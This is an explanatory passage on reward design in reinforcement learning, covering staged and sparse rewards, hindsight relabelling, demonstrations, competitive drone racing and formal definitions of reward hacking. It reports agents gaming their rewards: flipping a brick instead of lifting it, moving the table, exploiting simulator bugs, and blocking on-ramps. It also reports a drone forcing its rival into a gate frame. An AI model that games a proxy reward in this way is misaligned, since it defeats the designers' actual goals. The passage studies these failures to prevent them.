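Agents got further with each stage added to the reward, but in the standard setting only those trained with the full reward progressed from grasping to stacking. The full reward includes a term for bringing the held brick to the second one, the part of the task where the other agents had stopped. The final policy for the whole task succeeded in 95.5% of 1,000 random starts. Training took fewer than 10 million steps, which would take about nine hours on 16 real robots.

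The choice of starting states mattered as much as the reward. When Popov and colleagues started episodes at random points along the movements of an agent that could already stack, all the agents learned the full task from the stacking reward alone within a million steps. This method requires a controller or a person who can already do the task, instead of the engineer who describes its parts for staged rewards.

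To calculate such a reward, a real robot also has to know where the bricks are. The simulator supplied their exact positions, but a laboratory would have needed extra sensors. A year later, *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018) reported that a real Sawyer arm had learned to stack Lego blocks in less than two hours. The arm learned with soft Q-learning, an algorithm that, like SAC, rewards randomness in the policy, but it still needed a shaping term to learn stacking.

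### The flipped brick

Popov and colleagues warned that staged rewards need great care. While they were designing the components, they met three failures:

- the agent grasped the brick in a way that made stacking it impossible
- the agent kept holding the brick, because it would lose the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward
- the agent flipped the brick over without lifting it

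In the second failure, the agent gets stuck at an intermediate stage. Suppose 60 steps remain and the arm earns 0.25 points per step for holding the brick, or 15 points without discounting. If it tries to stack the brick, it earns nothing for 10 steps and then, if it succeeds, 1 point per step, or 50 points. A failed attempt earns nothing. Trying is therefore worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 30% of the time. An agent early in training rarely succeeds, so it keeps holding the brick, for the same reason that a clumsy walker stands still.

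Krakovna and colleagues explain that the agent flipped the brick because the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down puts that face on top, so the agent could raise it without picking the brick up. For a brick lying flat, measuring the height of the centre instead would have removed this advantage, because flipping the brick leaves its centre at the same height.

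Accounts of this case differ on what went wrong. Krakovna and colleagues use it as an example of how hard it is to specify a final outcome. They suggest also requiring that the brick's top face be above its bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the other brick. Popov and colleagues describe the faulty term as a reward for grasping, an intermediate stage. By their account, the error was in this intermediate reward rather than in the reward for stacked bricks. They found and corrected the mistake during design, and their final agents stacked the bricks.

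### The arm that moved the table

A reward that correctly specifies the outcome can also fail if the simulation allows an unintended way to reach it. In 2018, Chopra reported such a case to OpenAI, which maintained the FetchPush task. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the arm was supposed to slide a block to a target position on a table, but it moved the table instead.

OpenAI introduced FetchPush in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018) as one of a set of tasks with sparse rewards, which depend only on whether the robot has reached the goal. In the current version, the block must be within 5 centimetres of its target to count as a success. The agent had learned with hindsight experience replay, a method that treats failed attempts as successes at reaching some other goal, so its reward had no hand-designed distance terms or stages that could have misled it.

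The block did reach the target, as the reward required. The designers apparently assumed that the table would stay still, but neither the reward nor the simulator enforced this. Fixing the table to the floor or ending the episode whenever the table moves would close the loophole. Adding more guidance on how to push would have made moving the table comparatively less rewarding, but would not have prevented it.

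### Failures outside the reward

Other parts of a training pipeline can go wrong in similar ways. Bora trained a humanoid in four stages, over about 13,500 rounds of training on one laptop, and describes failures in the rule that made the task harder, the tests of the finished policy and the movements the robot had to copy. The numbers come from this one policy, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often.

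A curriculum makes a task harder as the agent improves, and a gate is the rule that decides when. The humanoid had to copy a leg lift, and the gate raised the target height whenever the average error over ten joints was below 0.25 radians. The height rose seven times, as fast as the gate allowed, but the robot kept both feet on the ground. The hip that should have raised the leg missed its target by 1.03 radians (59 degrees).

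The error was small once averaged over ten joints and the whole movement. If one joint is off by 1.03 radians for 30% of the movement, it adds only 1.03 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.03 radians to the average. With the other joints perfect, that hip would have had to be off by more than 8 radians, which is more than a full turn, for the gate to stop the robot from advancing. A rule against falling didn't help, because a robot with both feet on the ground rarely falls.

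Bora recommends using the largest error of any joint involved and checking that the lifted foot leaves the ground. Engineers should also record how often a gate stops the agent from advancing, since a gate that never does so gives no evidence that the agent has learned anything. A gate can also be too strict. One rule required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the lift, but at half height, the movement the agent was supposed to copy had the foot in the air for only about 30%.

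The training software also has to save the curriculum's progress along with the network. When training moved to a new stage, the robot's speed range fell from 1.7 to 1.0 metres per second because the software had saved only the network's state. The range didn't increase again for 2,000 rounds, so the agent got no practice at the higher speeds.

During training, the robot's foot appeared to reach 61–69% of its target height, but without exploration noise the same policy didn't lift the foot at all. The noise had been tipping the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre enough to count as lift. Counting height only when the foot carried almost no weight removed this error.

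In a test of balance, pushing the robot from one side at 0.5 metres per second knocked it over 88% of the time, while pushing it from the same side at 2 metres per second knocked it over only 50% of the time. This result was misleading because the simulator had started all 32 robots together and pushed them at the same moment, so the push always arrived at the same point in the stride. Testing more robots would have made the estimates more precise but still misleading. When Bora pushed each robot at a random moment within one second, falls while walking increased steadily from 3% for the weakest push to 47% for the strongest.

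Unlike the flipped brick, this error did not come from an agent learning an exploit. Bora calls both "proxy divergence", meaning that a measure indicates success when the thing it stands for is missing. The grouping helps find faults, but the repairs differ, because a better test gives the designers correct information about a policy, while a better reward changes the policy itself.

The first leg lifts that Bora wrote by hand for the robot to copy respected every joint's limits but were impossible to perform. With one leg raised, the robot's centre of mass was 21 centimetres to the side of the foot it stood on, so it would have fallen. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, starting positions and exploration, but none made the robot stand on one leg. When a movement is impossible, the reward for copying it is highest for the closest possible movement, which here was keeping both feet down.

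Leaning the supporting leg moved the centre of mass by about 0.95 centimetres per degree, so a 20-degree lean left it only 2 centimetres off. Bora then added the corrected movement to the policy's commands, so an output of zero reproduced it and the agent only had to learn adjustments. Even without adjustments, the foot stayed off the ground for the whole movement. A policy that had to learn the lean from the reward alone leaned only 1 to 3 of the 20 degrees needed.

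## Learning from sparse rewards without shaping

Researchers can also keep the reward sparse and make successes easier to find. The agent then has no hand-written shaping reward to exploit, but it still needs some successes because DDPG learns nothing useful while every reward is the same. Researchers have provided these successes by relabelling failed attempts, recording demonstrations, choosing tasks that random movements sometimes solve, and training two agents against each other.

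### Relabelling a failed attempt

A hockey shot that misses to the right of the net would have scored if the net had been further to the right. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea to get information from failed episodes. Its method, HER, gives the actor and the critic a goal as an extra input, such as a target position for a block. The reward is 0 if the block is within a set distance of the goal and −1 otherwise. After each episode, the algorithm stores every transition with its original goal and again with goals that the block did reach, recalculating the reward each time.

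Suppose an arm tries to push a block to the 30 cm mark, but the block stops at 12 cm. In one time step of this episode, the block moved from 6 to 8 cm. With a tolerance of 5 cm and γ = 0.98, the discount factor in the HER experiments, DDPG's targets for the critic could be:

| Goal | Distance from goal after the step | Reward | Target y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm (original) | 22 cm | −1 | −1 + 0.98 × (−50) = −50 |
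| 12 cm (relabelled) | 4 cm | 0 | 0 + 0.98 × 0 = 0 |

The first row assumes that the critic predicts a reward of −1 at every future step, which gives a discounted total of −1 / (1 − 0.98) = −50. The second assumes that it has learned that the block will stay near the 12 cm mark. With the original goal, a softer push would have had the same target of −50. With the relabelled goal, a push that moved the block only to 6.5 cm would have left it outside the tolerance and earned −1. The critic's prediction therefore depends on the action when the goal is relabelled, and its gradient can be used to train the actor.

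The relabelled transition is still valid evidence because the goal affects what the arm does but not how the block responds. However, the learning algorithm must be able to learn from actions that the agent chose for a different goal. DDPG can do this, but PPO learns only from actions chosen by its current policy. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, OpenAI's follow-up to the HER paper, listed combining HER with PPO as an open problem.

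Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested relabelling on a puzzle in which the agent flips one bit at a time to turn one row of bits into another. DQN alone solved the puzzle with up to 13 bits, or about 8,000 possible rows. With HER, it solved the puzzle with 50 bits, or about 10¹⁵ possible rows, too many to find the right one by chance.

### Pushing, sliding and lifting

"Hindsight Experience Replay" then tested HER with DDPG on a simulated seven-joint Fetch arm. The arm had to push a box across a table, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, or lift a box to a target in the air. Over five runs per task, DDPG alone solved none of the tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states led to some progress, but only on sliding. DDPG with HER solved all three tasks almost perfectly.

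Half of the training episodes for the lifting task started with the box already in the gripper, and without this the researchers could not train any successful policy. They later found that the arm could learn from ordinary starting positions if some of the targets were on the table instead of in the air. The easier targets presumably let it succeed before it could lift anything.

The choice of new goals also mattered. The best results came from adding four or eight goals per transition, picked at random from positions the object reached later in the same episode. Only this method solved sliding almost perfectly. Goals from unrelated episodes worked worst. With four new goals, 80% of the stored transitions are relabelled ones. Performance fell with more than eight because too little data about the original goals remained.

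Hindsight experience replay (HER) works a little like a curriculum that nobody has to design. An untrained arm barely moves the box, so its first relabelled goals are close by. As the arm learns to push the box further, the goals it reaches by accident become harder. HER also helped when the target was the same in every episode, although training on many targets was faster.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tried the lifting policy on a real Fetch robot, which estimated the box's position from camera images. The policy succeeded in 2 of 5 attempts. After they retrained it in simulation with random errors of about 1 cm in its observations, it succeeded in all 5.

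### Shaped rewards with hindsight replay

In the same paper, Andrychowicz and colleagues tested shaping by replacing the sparse reward with several formulas based on the object's distance from the target. Some rewarded closeness and others rewarded each reduction in distance. Neither DDPG nor DDPG with HER solved any of the three tasks with any of these rewards. Rescaling the distances, capping large ones and adding a term for moving the gripper towards the object didn't help either.

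"Hindsight Experience Replay" suggests that the shaped rewards differed too much from the success condition and that penalties for moving the box the wrong way discouraged exploration. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box at all. This can happen with minus the squared distance, which worked best of the shaped rewards. Suppose the box is 20 cm from the target and a clumsy shove moves it 5 cm in a random direction. The squared distance rises from 400 to an average of 400 + 25 = 425, so an arm that can't yet aim gets more reward by leaving the box alone. With the sparse reward, a bad shove doesn't lower the reward, because the arm was already receiving −1.

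*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* repeated the comparison in 2018 and found a less extreme result. HER could learn from dense rewards but did best with sparse ones, while DDPG without HER usually learned more easily from dense rewards. The total failure of shaping in the first paper was therefore probably specific to its settings. Once relabelling provides plenty of successes, a dense reward helps less, and its disadvantages remain.

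The follow-up paper proposes two such disadvantages but does not test them separately. A critic for a dense reward has to predict a complicated function of distances and rotations, while a critic for a sparse reward mainly has to tell success from failure. A dense reward also favours the direct route. A robot hand may need to grip an object firmly before turning it, but a reward for turning the object towards the goal encourages the hand to start turning it immediately. Sparse rewards had a large advantage in the tasks with a 24-joint robot hand, though even with sparse rewards HER did not fully learn to manipulate a pen.

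HER needs a task with many possible goals and a rule for recalculating the reward for each one. It is less useful for winning a race, since relabelling a defeat with the goal of finishing last teaches the agent little about how to finish first. Relabelling can also mislead the critic if outcomes are random. If an action ends the episode in one of 1,000 equally likely states, it reaches any particular goal once in 1,000 attempts on average, but relabelling each attempt with the state it reached makes the action appear to succeed every time. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* describes this bias but reports that it had not caused problems in practice.

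### Demonstrations in DDPG's replay buffer

A person who can do the task can supply the first successes. In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) put recorded demonstrations into DDPG's replay buffer before training and kept them there permanently. Each demonstration is a series of ordinary transitions, so DDPG can learn from it as it does from its own experience. The rewarded transitions are available from the first update, before the actor has had time for the drift to an extreme that Matheron and colleagues observed.

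A demonstration of 25 steps contains only one rewarded transition, the last. Vecerik and colleagues therefore made several other changes to DDPG:

- The algorithm samples a transition more often if the critic predicted it badly, and gives demonstrations an additional boost.
- Some of the critic's targets add up the actual rewards over several steps before using a prediction. With five steps, for example, the final reward directly affects the targets of the last five transitions instead of only the last one.
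- The networks train 40 times per time step, so they use each transition more often.

The multi-step targets may also make DDPG less likely to reach its fixed point, because they include the rewards the demonstrator later earned instead of depending entirely on what the current actor would do next.

The tasks were to insert a peg into a hole, a hard drive into a computer case, a flexible clip into its housing and a cable into a socket. Distance to the goal is a poor guide in these tasks because the plug can reach the bottom of the socket only through the opening. With a simple distance reward, DDPG soon pressed the plug against the outside of the socket, close to the goal, and never explored the opening. The researchers had to write a two-stage reward, first for reaching the opening and then for going in, and balance the stages carefully. Their sparse reward was 10 for a successful insertion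 and 0 otherwise.

A person recorded demonstrations by guiding a real Sawyer arm by hand while a simulated arm copied it. Recording 100 of them took 10 to 15 minutes per task. Over 64 training runs per setting, the agents with demonstrations always did better than ordinary DDPG, even when DDPG had the two-stage reward. They usually inserted the object in a quarter to half of the steps the person needed. A network that only imitated the demonstrations did poorly on every task, so trial and error improved on imitation alone.

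This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because only one agent had demonstrations. When both agents had them, the sparse reward worked nearly as well as the two-stage one, so the demonstrations had largely replaced the hand-designed reward. A single demonstration was enough for the agent to learn to insert the clip, and 50 worked about as well as 100. On a real arm, the agent with demonstrations and the sparse reward also learned faster than DDPG with the shaped reward, though this result comes from only two runs.

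Demonstrations can also help where HER fails. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) tested a demonstration-based method on pushing, sliding and lifting, again with a sparse reward. The paper left out the favourable starting positions for lifting, and without them HER alone failed every time. The demonstration-based method did much better than the alternatives.

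Recent methods still use both ideas. SLOPE (Li et al., 2026), which learns a potential from a sparse reward, starts with demonstrations and adds the agent's successful attempts to them during training.

### A cost for every step

In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Vasan, Wang and colleagues used neither relabelling nor demonstrations. Their agent receives −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, so its undiscounted return is minus the number of steps it takes.

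With a reward of −1 per step, a racing car could gain by crashing early if a crash ended the episode. Vasan and colleagues avoid this problem by ending an episode only when the agent reaches the goal. If the agent runs out of time, it restarts from a different position with the same goal, and the reset time also counts against it. For example, if an agent with a 100-step limit and a 20-step reset penalty times out three times and then reaches the goal in 25 steps, its return is −3 × 120 − 25 = −385.

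They compared this reward with two others on Reacher, a task in which a simulated two-joint arm moves its fingertip to a target:

| Reward | Outside the target | Inside the target | Episode ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding | Minus the distance | 1 | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 0 | 1 | After 1,000 steps |
| Step cost | −1 | – | On reaching the target almost at rest |

The researchers trained 30 SAC agents with each reward, on an easy version of the task with a large target and a hard version with a small one. Agents with the guiding reward learned fastest, and those with the step cost learned slowest and least consistently. But after training, the step-cost agents reached the target about three times as fast as the others on the easy version and twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed in it longer. Even when all the agents were scored with the guiding reward, the step-cost agents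 matched the guided ones on the easy version and beat them on the hard one.

Both rewards give the same incentive to reach the target quickly, so a better optimum does not explain why the sparse reward did better. If an arm reaches the target after N steps and stays there, with γ = 0.99, the contact reward gives a return of about 100 × 0.99ᴺ and the step cost gives about 100 × 0.99ᴺ − 100. These returns differ only by a constant, so arriving after 10 steps instead of 20 adds 8.6 to either one. An ideal learner would therefore be equally fast with both.

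The difference probably comes from the way episodes end. An arm that reaches the target after 50 steps spends 95% of a 1,000-step episode resting there, which teaches it little about getting there faster. With the step cost, it immediately starts a new attempt. The step-cost version also required the arm to arrive almost at rest. The other agents were trained without this rule and had trouble slowing down enough when tested on the step-cost task. The experiment therefore supports the combination of reward and termination condition, and it's unclear how much the reward alone contributed.

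### How often chance must succeed

An agent that receives a constant penalty at each step can learn only if its first, random movements sometimes reach the goal. Vasan and colleagues measured how often random movements reached the goal in 20,000 steps and found that this frequency predicted later learning in Reacher and in Ball-in-Cup, where the agent swings a ball into a cup.

The suggested minimum is about ten successes per 20,000 steps. SAC drew 256 transitions for each update, so at this rate about one update in eight includes a success (256 × 10 / 20,000 = 0.13). The replay buffer of 100,000 transitions would hold about 50 successes. An engineer can check the success rate before training, and at ordinary control speeds the check takes at most about 35 minutes on a real robot.

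The time limit affects the number of successes. A longer limit gives the agent more time to find the goal, but also lets it stay stuck longer in unhelpful states. Vasan and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the limit. Changing it doesn't change the task, because a timeout doesn't end the episode.

They tested the rule on four real robots that learned from camera images, with five training runs each:

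| Robot and goal | Time limit | Chance successes in 20,000 steps | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm, move its camera close to a bean bag | 3, 6 or 30 s | 12.6, 13.0 or 7.8 | 60,000 |
| UR5 arm, reach a red target on a screen | 6 s | 14.4 | 100,000 |
| Create, a wheeled robot, drive to a green note | 15 s | 18.8 | 100,000 |
| Vector, a small wheeled robot, find its charger | 30 s | 11 | 160,000 |

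All four robots learned their tasks. Training took 1.1 hours of movement for the UR5 and 4.4 hours for the Vector, not counting resets and charging. On the two arms, the researchers also trained policies with a guiding reward based on how large and central the target appeared in the image. The step-cost policies were slightly faster than these and stayed on target longer, but their advantage was much smaller than in simulation.

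These tasks suit the method because a robot that moves at random will sometimes end up facing a nearby object. Stacking bricks suits it less well because random movements almost never produce a stack.

### Aligning crystals

In a 2026 experiment on aligning crystals, an agent learned more slowly with a sparse reward than with a dense one, but it caught up. To study a crystal with X-rays, researchers often have to turn it until one of its symmetry axes points along the beam. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* trained an agent to do this from simulated diffraction patterns, the spots that the X-rays leave on a detector. At each step, the agent could turn the crystal by up to 10 degrees around each of two axes, and it succeeded when the alignment error was below 5 degrees.

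The sparse reward was −1 per step and 100 for success. The dense one also gave 100 for success, but at step t it added

100 × (reduction in angular distance) / (starting distance × √t)

An agent that starts 60 degrees away and gets 10 degrees closer on its first step earns 16.7 points. The same improvement on the fourth step earns only 8.3, which encourages the agent to hurry. The reward isn't potential-based, because turning 10 degrees towards the target on the first step and back on the second earns 16.7 − 11.8 = 4.9 points, although the crystal is back where it started. This gain is small compared with the 100 points for success, and it shrinks as t grows.

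The researchers made this comparison on cubic crystals. They used the dense reward for the rest of their work because it made learning faster and more reliable.

The sparse reward probably worked because random turns often succeed by chance in this task. A cubic crystal has three equivalent axes, each with two ends, so there are six correct directions. About 1.1% of all directions lie within 5 degrees of one of them. If random turns sampled directions evenly, 20,000 steps would include more than 200 successes, about twenty times the minimum that Vasan and colleagues suggest. Real random turns sample directions less evenly, but the margin is large.

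### Four ways to train a racing drone

Random flying will not win a race against a good opponent, so in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two drones against each other from the start. The drones are 32-gram quadcopters that fly through a series of gates. Each has its own actor and critic, and a version of PPO trains both at once. The actor receives the drone's speed and orientation, the positions of the next two gates, and the opponent's position and speed, and it outputs the thrust and the rates of rotation.

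The paper compares four set-ups:

| Set-up | Opponent in training | Main reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, alone | No | Progress towards the next gate |
| Sparse, alone | No | Passing gates and completing laps |
| Dense, competitive | Yes | Progress, plus distance gained on the opponent |
| Sparse, competitive | Yes | Passing gates and completing laps, with more for leading |

In the sparse competitive set-up, a drone earns 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind its opponent, and 50 for completing a lap first. It loses 2 points for a final crash, 0.1 for each step in contact with something, and a little for rotating fast. Both tracks have six gate passages per lap, so a drone that leads throughout earns 110 points per lap and one that follows earns 30, before penalties.

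Pasumarti and colleagues describe this as rewarding a win without prescribing how to fly. But a fast drone passes a gate about every 0.8 seconds, or every 40 decisions, so it is rewarded much more often than if it earned a single point for winning the race. The gates also mark the route. The experiment tests whether agents need guidance between gates, but it doesn't show that they could learn from the final result alone.

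### Flying alone, with and without obstacles

Before the races, each policy trained alone flew 50 runs of three laps on four simulated courses. One track was a figure of eight, and the other was a more complex course with a steep dive:

| Course | Dense: lap time | Dense: runs completed | Sparse: lap time | Sparse: runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s | 100% |
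| Figure of eight with obstacles | – | 0% | 5.72 s | 98% |
| Complex | 5.68 s | 98% | 6.42 s | 94% |
| Complex with obstacles | – | 0% | 10.08 s | 0% |

Without obstacles, policies trained with the dense reward flew laps 10 to 12% shorter. With obstacles, they never completed a lap. The obstacles forced the drone to fly away from the next gate before reaching it, and Pasumarti and colleagues attribute the failures to the progress reward discouraging this.

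The dense reward more likely made the detour hard to discover than made it a bad policy. Backing away by a metre loses one unit of progress and covering that metre again regains it, so without discounting, the total for reaching the gate is unchanged. But the first part of the detour always lowered the reward, while an agent that flies straight at the gate gets good rewards until it hits the obstacle. On the figure of eight, the dense policy hit something 175 times in 50 runs.

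The sparse reward does not penalize exploration in this way, but policies trained with it did not always learn to finish the course. On the complex course with obstacles, the policy completed a few single laps but never a full run.

### Races in simulation

Pasumarti and colleagues raced every policy against every other, with 50 races of three laps on each course. The sparse competitive policy won 91.17% of its races on average. The sparse policy trained alone beat the dense one only occasionally, on the courses with obstacles. The advantage therefore came from combining the sparse reward with an opponent during training.

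The average makes the policy look somewhat stronger than it was. The policy raced three opponents on each of four courses, and in five of these twelve match-ups the opponent was a policy that had failed to complete the course. A competent policy should win nearly all such races. The five match-ups were against both dense policies on both courses with obstacles, and against the sparse policy trained alone on the harder of these courses.

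The results without obstacles are a better test of racing skill. Against the dense policy trained alone, the sparse competitive policy won all 50 races on the figure of eight and 42 of 50 on the complex course. On the figure of eight, however, it won only 62% of races against the sparse policy trained alone and 66% against the dense competitive policy. The races it didn't win include draws in which both drones crashed. According to the paper, these opponents often flew into it or behaved erratically, in ways it had not encountered in training.

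Adding a bonus for gaining on a rival to the dense reward didn't help. The resulting policy often lost more than the one trained alone, and it also failed with obstacles. A similar bonus improved Gran Turismo Sophy's racing. Pasumarti and colleagues think the two dense terms were hard to balance. Sophy's engineers tuned their weights for each track, so the bonus may just need more tuning than it got here.

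### How an opponent adjusts the difficulty

Racing an opponent turns small improvements in lap time into large differences in reward. A drone that trains alone presumably always counts as leading, so it earns 110 points for a lap whether the lap takes 6 seconds or 5. Flying faster helps it only through discounting and any extra gates it passes before the episode ends. Against an opponent that laps in 5.5 seconds, a 6-second lap earns about 30 points and a 5-second lap about 110.

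This works only if the opponent is about as good as the agent. A beginner racing a champion would be second at every gate, even if it flew slightly faster. If its opponent were very weak, it would lead at every gate and have little to gain by improving. When both drones start untrained and learn together, one can take the lead at first by flying slightly less badly than the other, which then has to fly better to win gates back. The standard rises with the drones' ability, so no engineer has to set a series of target lap times.

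A drone that passes a gate in second place still earns 5 points, so a losing drone keeps receiving rewards. In three training runs, the two drones alternated in earning the higher reward. Learning was less steady than when a single drone trained with the dense reward, but all three runs produced very competitive policies.

Training against one partner also has a drawback, as Sophy's designers had found. The agent learns to deal with the behaviour its partner shows, which may explain the weaker results against erratic opponents.

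### Flights with real drones

The researchers flew the policies on real drones without further training, using cameras around the room to track the drones' positions. On the figure of eight, the real speed of the dense policy trained alone differed from its simulated speed by 0.76 metres per second on average, compared with 0.43 for the sparse competitive policy. The sparse competitive policy also crashed less often and was the only one to complete the real figure of eight with obstacles. Both policies had trained in the same simulator with the same random variations. Pasumarti and colleagues suspect that an unpredictable opponent adds further variation to training, but they did not test this.

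Each pair of policies raced only three times on real drones. On the complex track, the sparse competitive policy won two races against the dense policy trained alone, and the third was a draw after a collision. On the figure of eight, it again did better than that policy head to head, but both had the same average win rate against all opponents. This was because the sparse competitive policy drew all three races against the dense competitive policy, which transferred badly to real drones and flew unpredictably. In those races, the sparse competitive drone crashed twice while clearly ahead and once when both drones rushed for the first gate.

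The drones also learned tactics that no reward term specified. On the complex track, a drone averaged 5.9 metres per second against an active opponent but slowed to 5.3 once the opponent crashed, which made sense because it could then collect the remaining points without taking risks. In one real race, the leading drone swung wide as it entered a gate and forced its rival into the frame. The reward includes no penalty for causing a rival's crash, and the surviving drone earns the full 110 points for every lap it still completes.

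## When reward hacking appears and how it is measured

The failures described so far fall into four groups, according to how an agent can gain reward without doing the task:

| Mechanism | Examples |
|---|---|
| A bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly | The boat circling three targets, the bicycle riding in circles, the cars that waited through green lights for the next red one |
| A gain from prolonging or ending an episode | The robot that threw its pancake high, a walking robot that does best by falling early because every step costs it reward |
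| A measured quantity that stands in for the wanted one | The flipped brick, the rally car sliding along the guard rail, cars driving round a stop line that covered only one lane |
| An error or omission in the simulator | The arm that moved the table, the small racing car that exploited an inaccurate tyre model |

These groups can overlap. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. They replaced the game's score with a reward for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running, so the plane survived without shooting and earned a high reward. These agents gained by prolonging the episode, which they could do only because of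 the simulator bug.

A reward can also go wrong by leaving a quantity out, as with the humanoid whose waist stayed at its 45-degree limit. Bora explains that if no reward term covers a joint's angle, even a tiny side benefit of turning the joint determines the best angle. If that benefit keeps growing along the joint's range, the best angle is at the limit.

### A definition based on pairs of policies

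Sorting past failures doesn't tell an engineer whether a new reward is safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed a formal test. They call the reward that the agent receives the proxy, and the reward that would express exactly what the designers want the true reward. The two are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

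where J is the expected return. Changing from π to π′ then raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

The answer depends on which policies the agent can adopt. One of their examples is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room is worth 1 point, but the proxy leaves out the kitchen. The table compares three possible policies, the last of which is an addition to their example:

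| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean only the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin, then clean the attic on heads and nothing on tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If only the first two policies are possible, the rewards are unhackable, because changing from the kitchen to the attic raises the proxy return and leaves the true return the same. Adding the third policy makes them hackable, because changing from the kitchen to the coin toss raises the proxy return from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the true return from 1 to 0.5.

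Without coin tosses, this proxy is safe for every combination of rooms. A proxy that covers only the attic is unsafe because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Wrong weights can cause the same problem. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy of 1 point per room is still unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5.

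### Why unhackable proxies are rare

The coin toss is an example of a much more general problem. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

where F(s, a) is the average number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The reward supplies the weights, and the policy determines the visit counts. If the agent can shift its visit counts slightly in any direction, almost any disagreement between two sets of weights leaves room for hacking.

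Suppose actions A and B each have a true reward of 1, while the proxy gives 2 for A and 1 for B. A third action, C, earns nothing under either. If a policy changes so that on average it takes A one more time, B 1.5 fewer times and C 0.5 more times, the proxy return changes by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the true return changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The proxy rewards all the right actions, and its only error is the weight on A.

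Skalse and colleagues proved that when all policies are allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. Potential-based shaping preserves the order because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. Multiplying the reward by a positive number also preserves it. Removing a term from a hand-designed reward or rounding its weights usually changes the order.

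The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that rewards don't depend on earlier history. It also assumes that the available policies include an open set, meaning a region in which the probability of every action can change a little in any direction. It makes no assumptions about how actions change the state. The result still holds for only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets contain such regions.

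The result changes if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, as with the robot that either cleans a room or doesn't. Every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward, as long as the policies on the list don't all have the same visit counts. The deterministic policies in a finite environment form such a list.

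DDPG's policies are deterministic, but continuous control has infinitely many states and actions, so neither the theorem nor this exception applies directly. The reasoning about small shifts probably still applies, because a small change in the actor's weights can slightly change how often a car brakes or how far it cuts a corner.

The theorem shows that nearly every proxy allows a harmful change of policy, but not that a learning algorithm will make that change. The definition also treats the two rewards alike, so a pair counts as hackable even if the policy with a low proxy return has a very high true return. Skalse and colleagues give the example of solving climate change, which an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to do. They suggest that future definitions could ignore small losses of true reward or consider how likely training is to reach each policy.

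### A definition based on a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the way engineers choose rewards. An engineer usually imagines some ordinary behaviour and writes a formula that matches the objective for that behaviour. Their definition therefore uses a reference policy, such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation with the true reward, r, is positive across the states and actions that the reference policy visits:

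r = average of [(proxy − its mean) / its standard deviation] × [(true − its mean) / its standard deviation]

Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. This excludes cases that people would not call hacking, such as optimising the exact opposite of the true reward, which is not a proxy, or learning a mediocre policy that still beats the reference.

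One test used a traffic simulation in which a few cars controlled by the agent shared a highway with simulated human drivers. The true reward is minus the total commute time, and the proxy is the average speed. When the controlled cars drive like people, higher speeds are associated with shorter commutes. After training on the proxy, the agent used its cars to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moved faster because nobody merged, but the cars on the ramps were stuck.

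The correlation did not reveal this problem because it reflects only what the reference policy does, and human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. The two rewards can differ by any amount in states that policy never visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation, and that reward can be arbitrarily low in those states.

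Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a condition under which hacking can't occur. Let g be the rise in average proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. Let χ² measure how much the two policies differ in the states and actions they visit. If the new policy never goes where the reference never goes, its true reward is at least as high as the reference's whenever

g ≥ √((1 − r²) × χ²)

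Suppose r = 0.8 and the new policy spends all its time in situations that make up 10% of the reference policy's time, visiting each ten times as often. Then χ² = 10 − 1 = 9, and the proxy must rise by √(0.36 × 9) = 1.8 standard deviations for this guarantee to hold. With r = 0.95, a rise of 0.94 standard deviations is enough. A smaller rise does not prove hacking, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

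The table shows the median true reward over five training runs in three of their environments. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands:

| Environment | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
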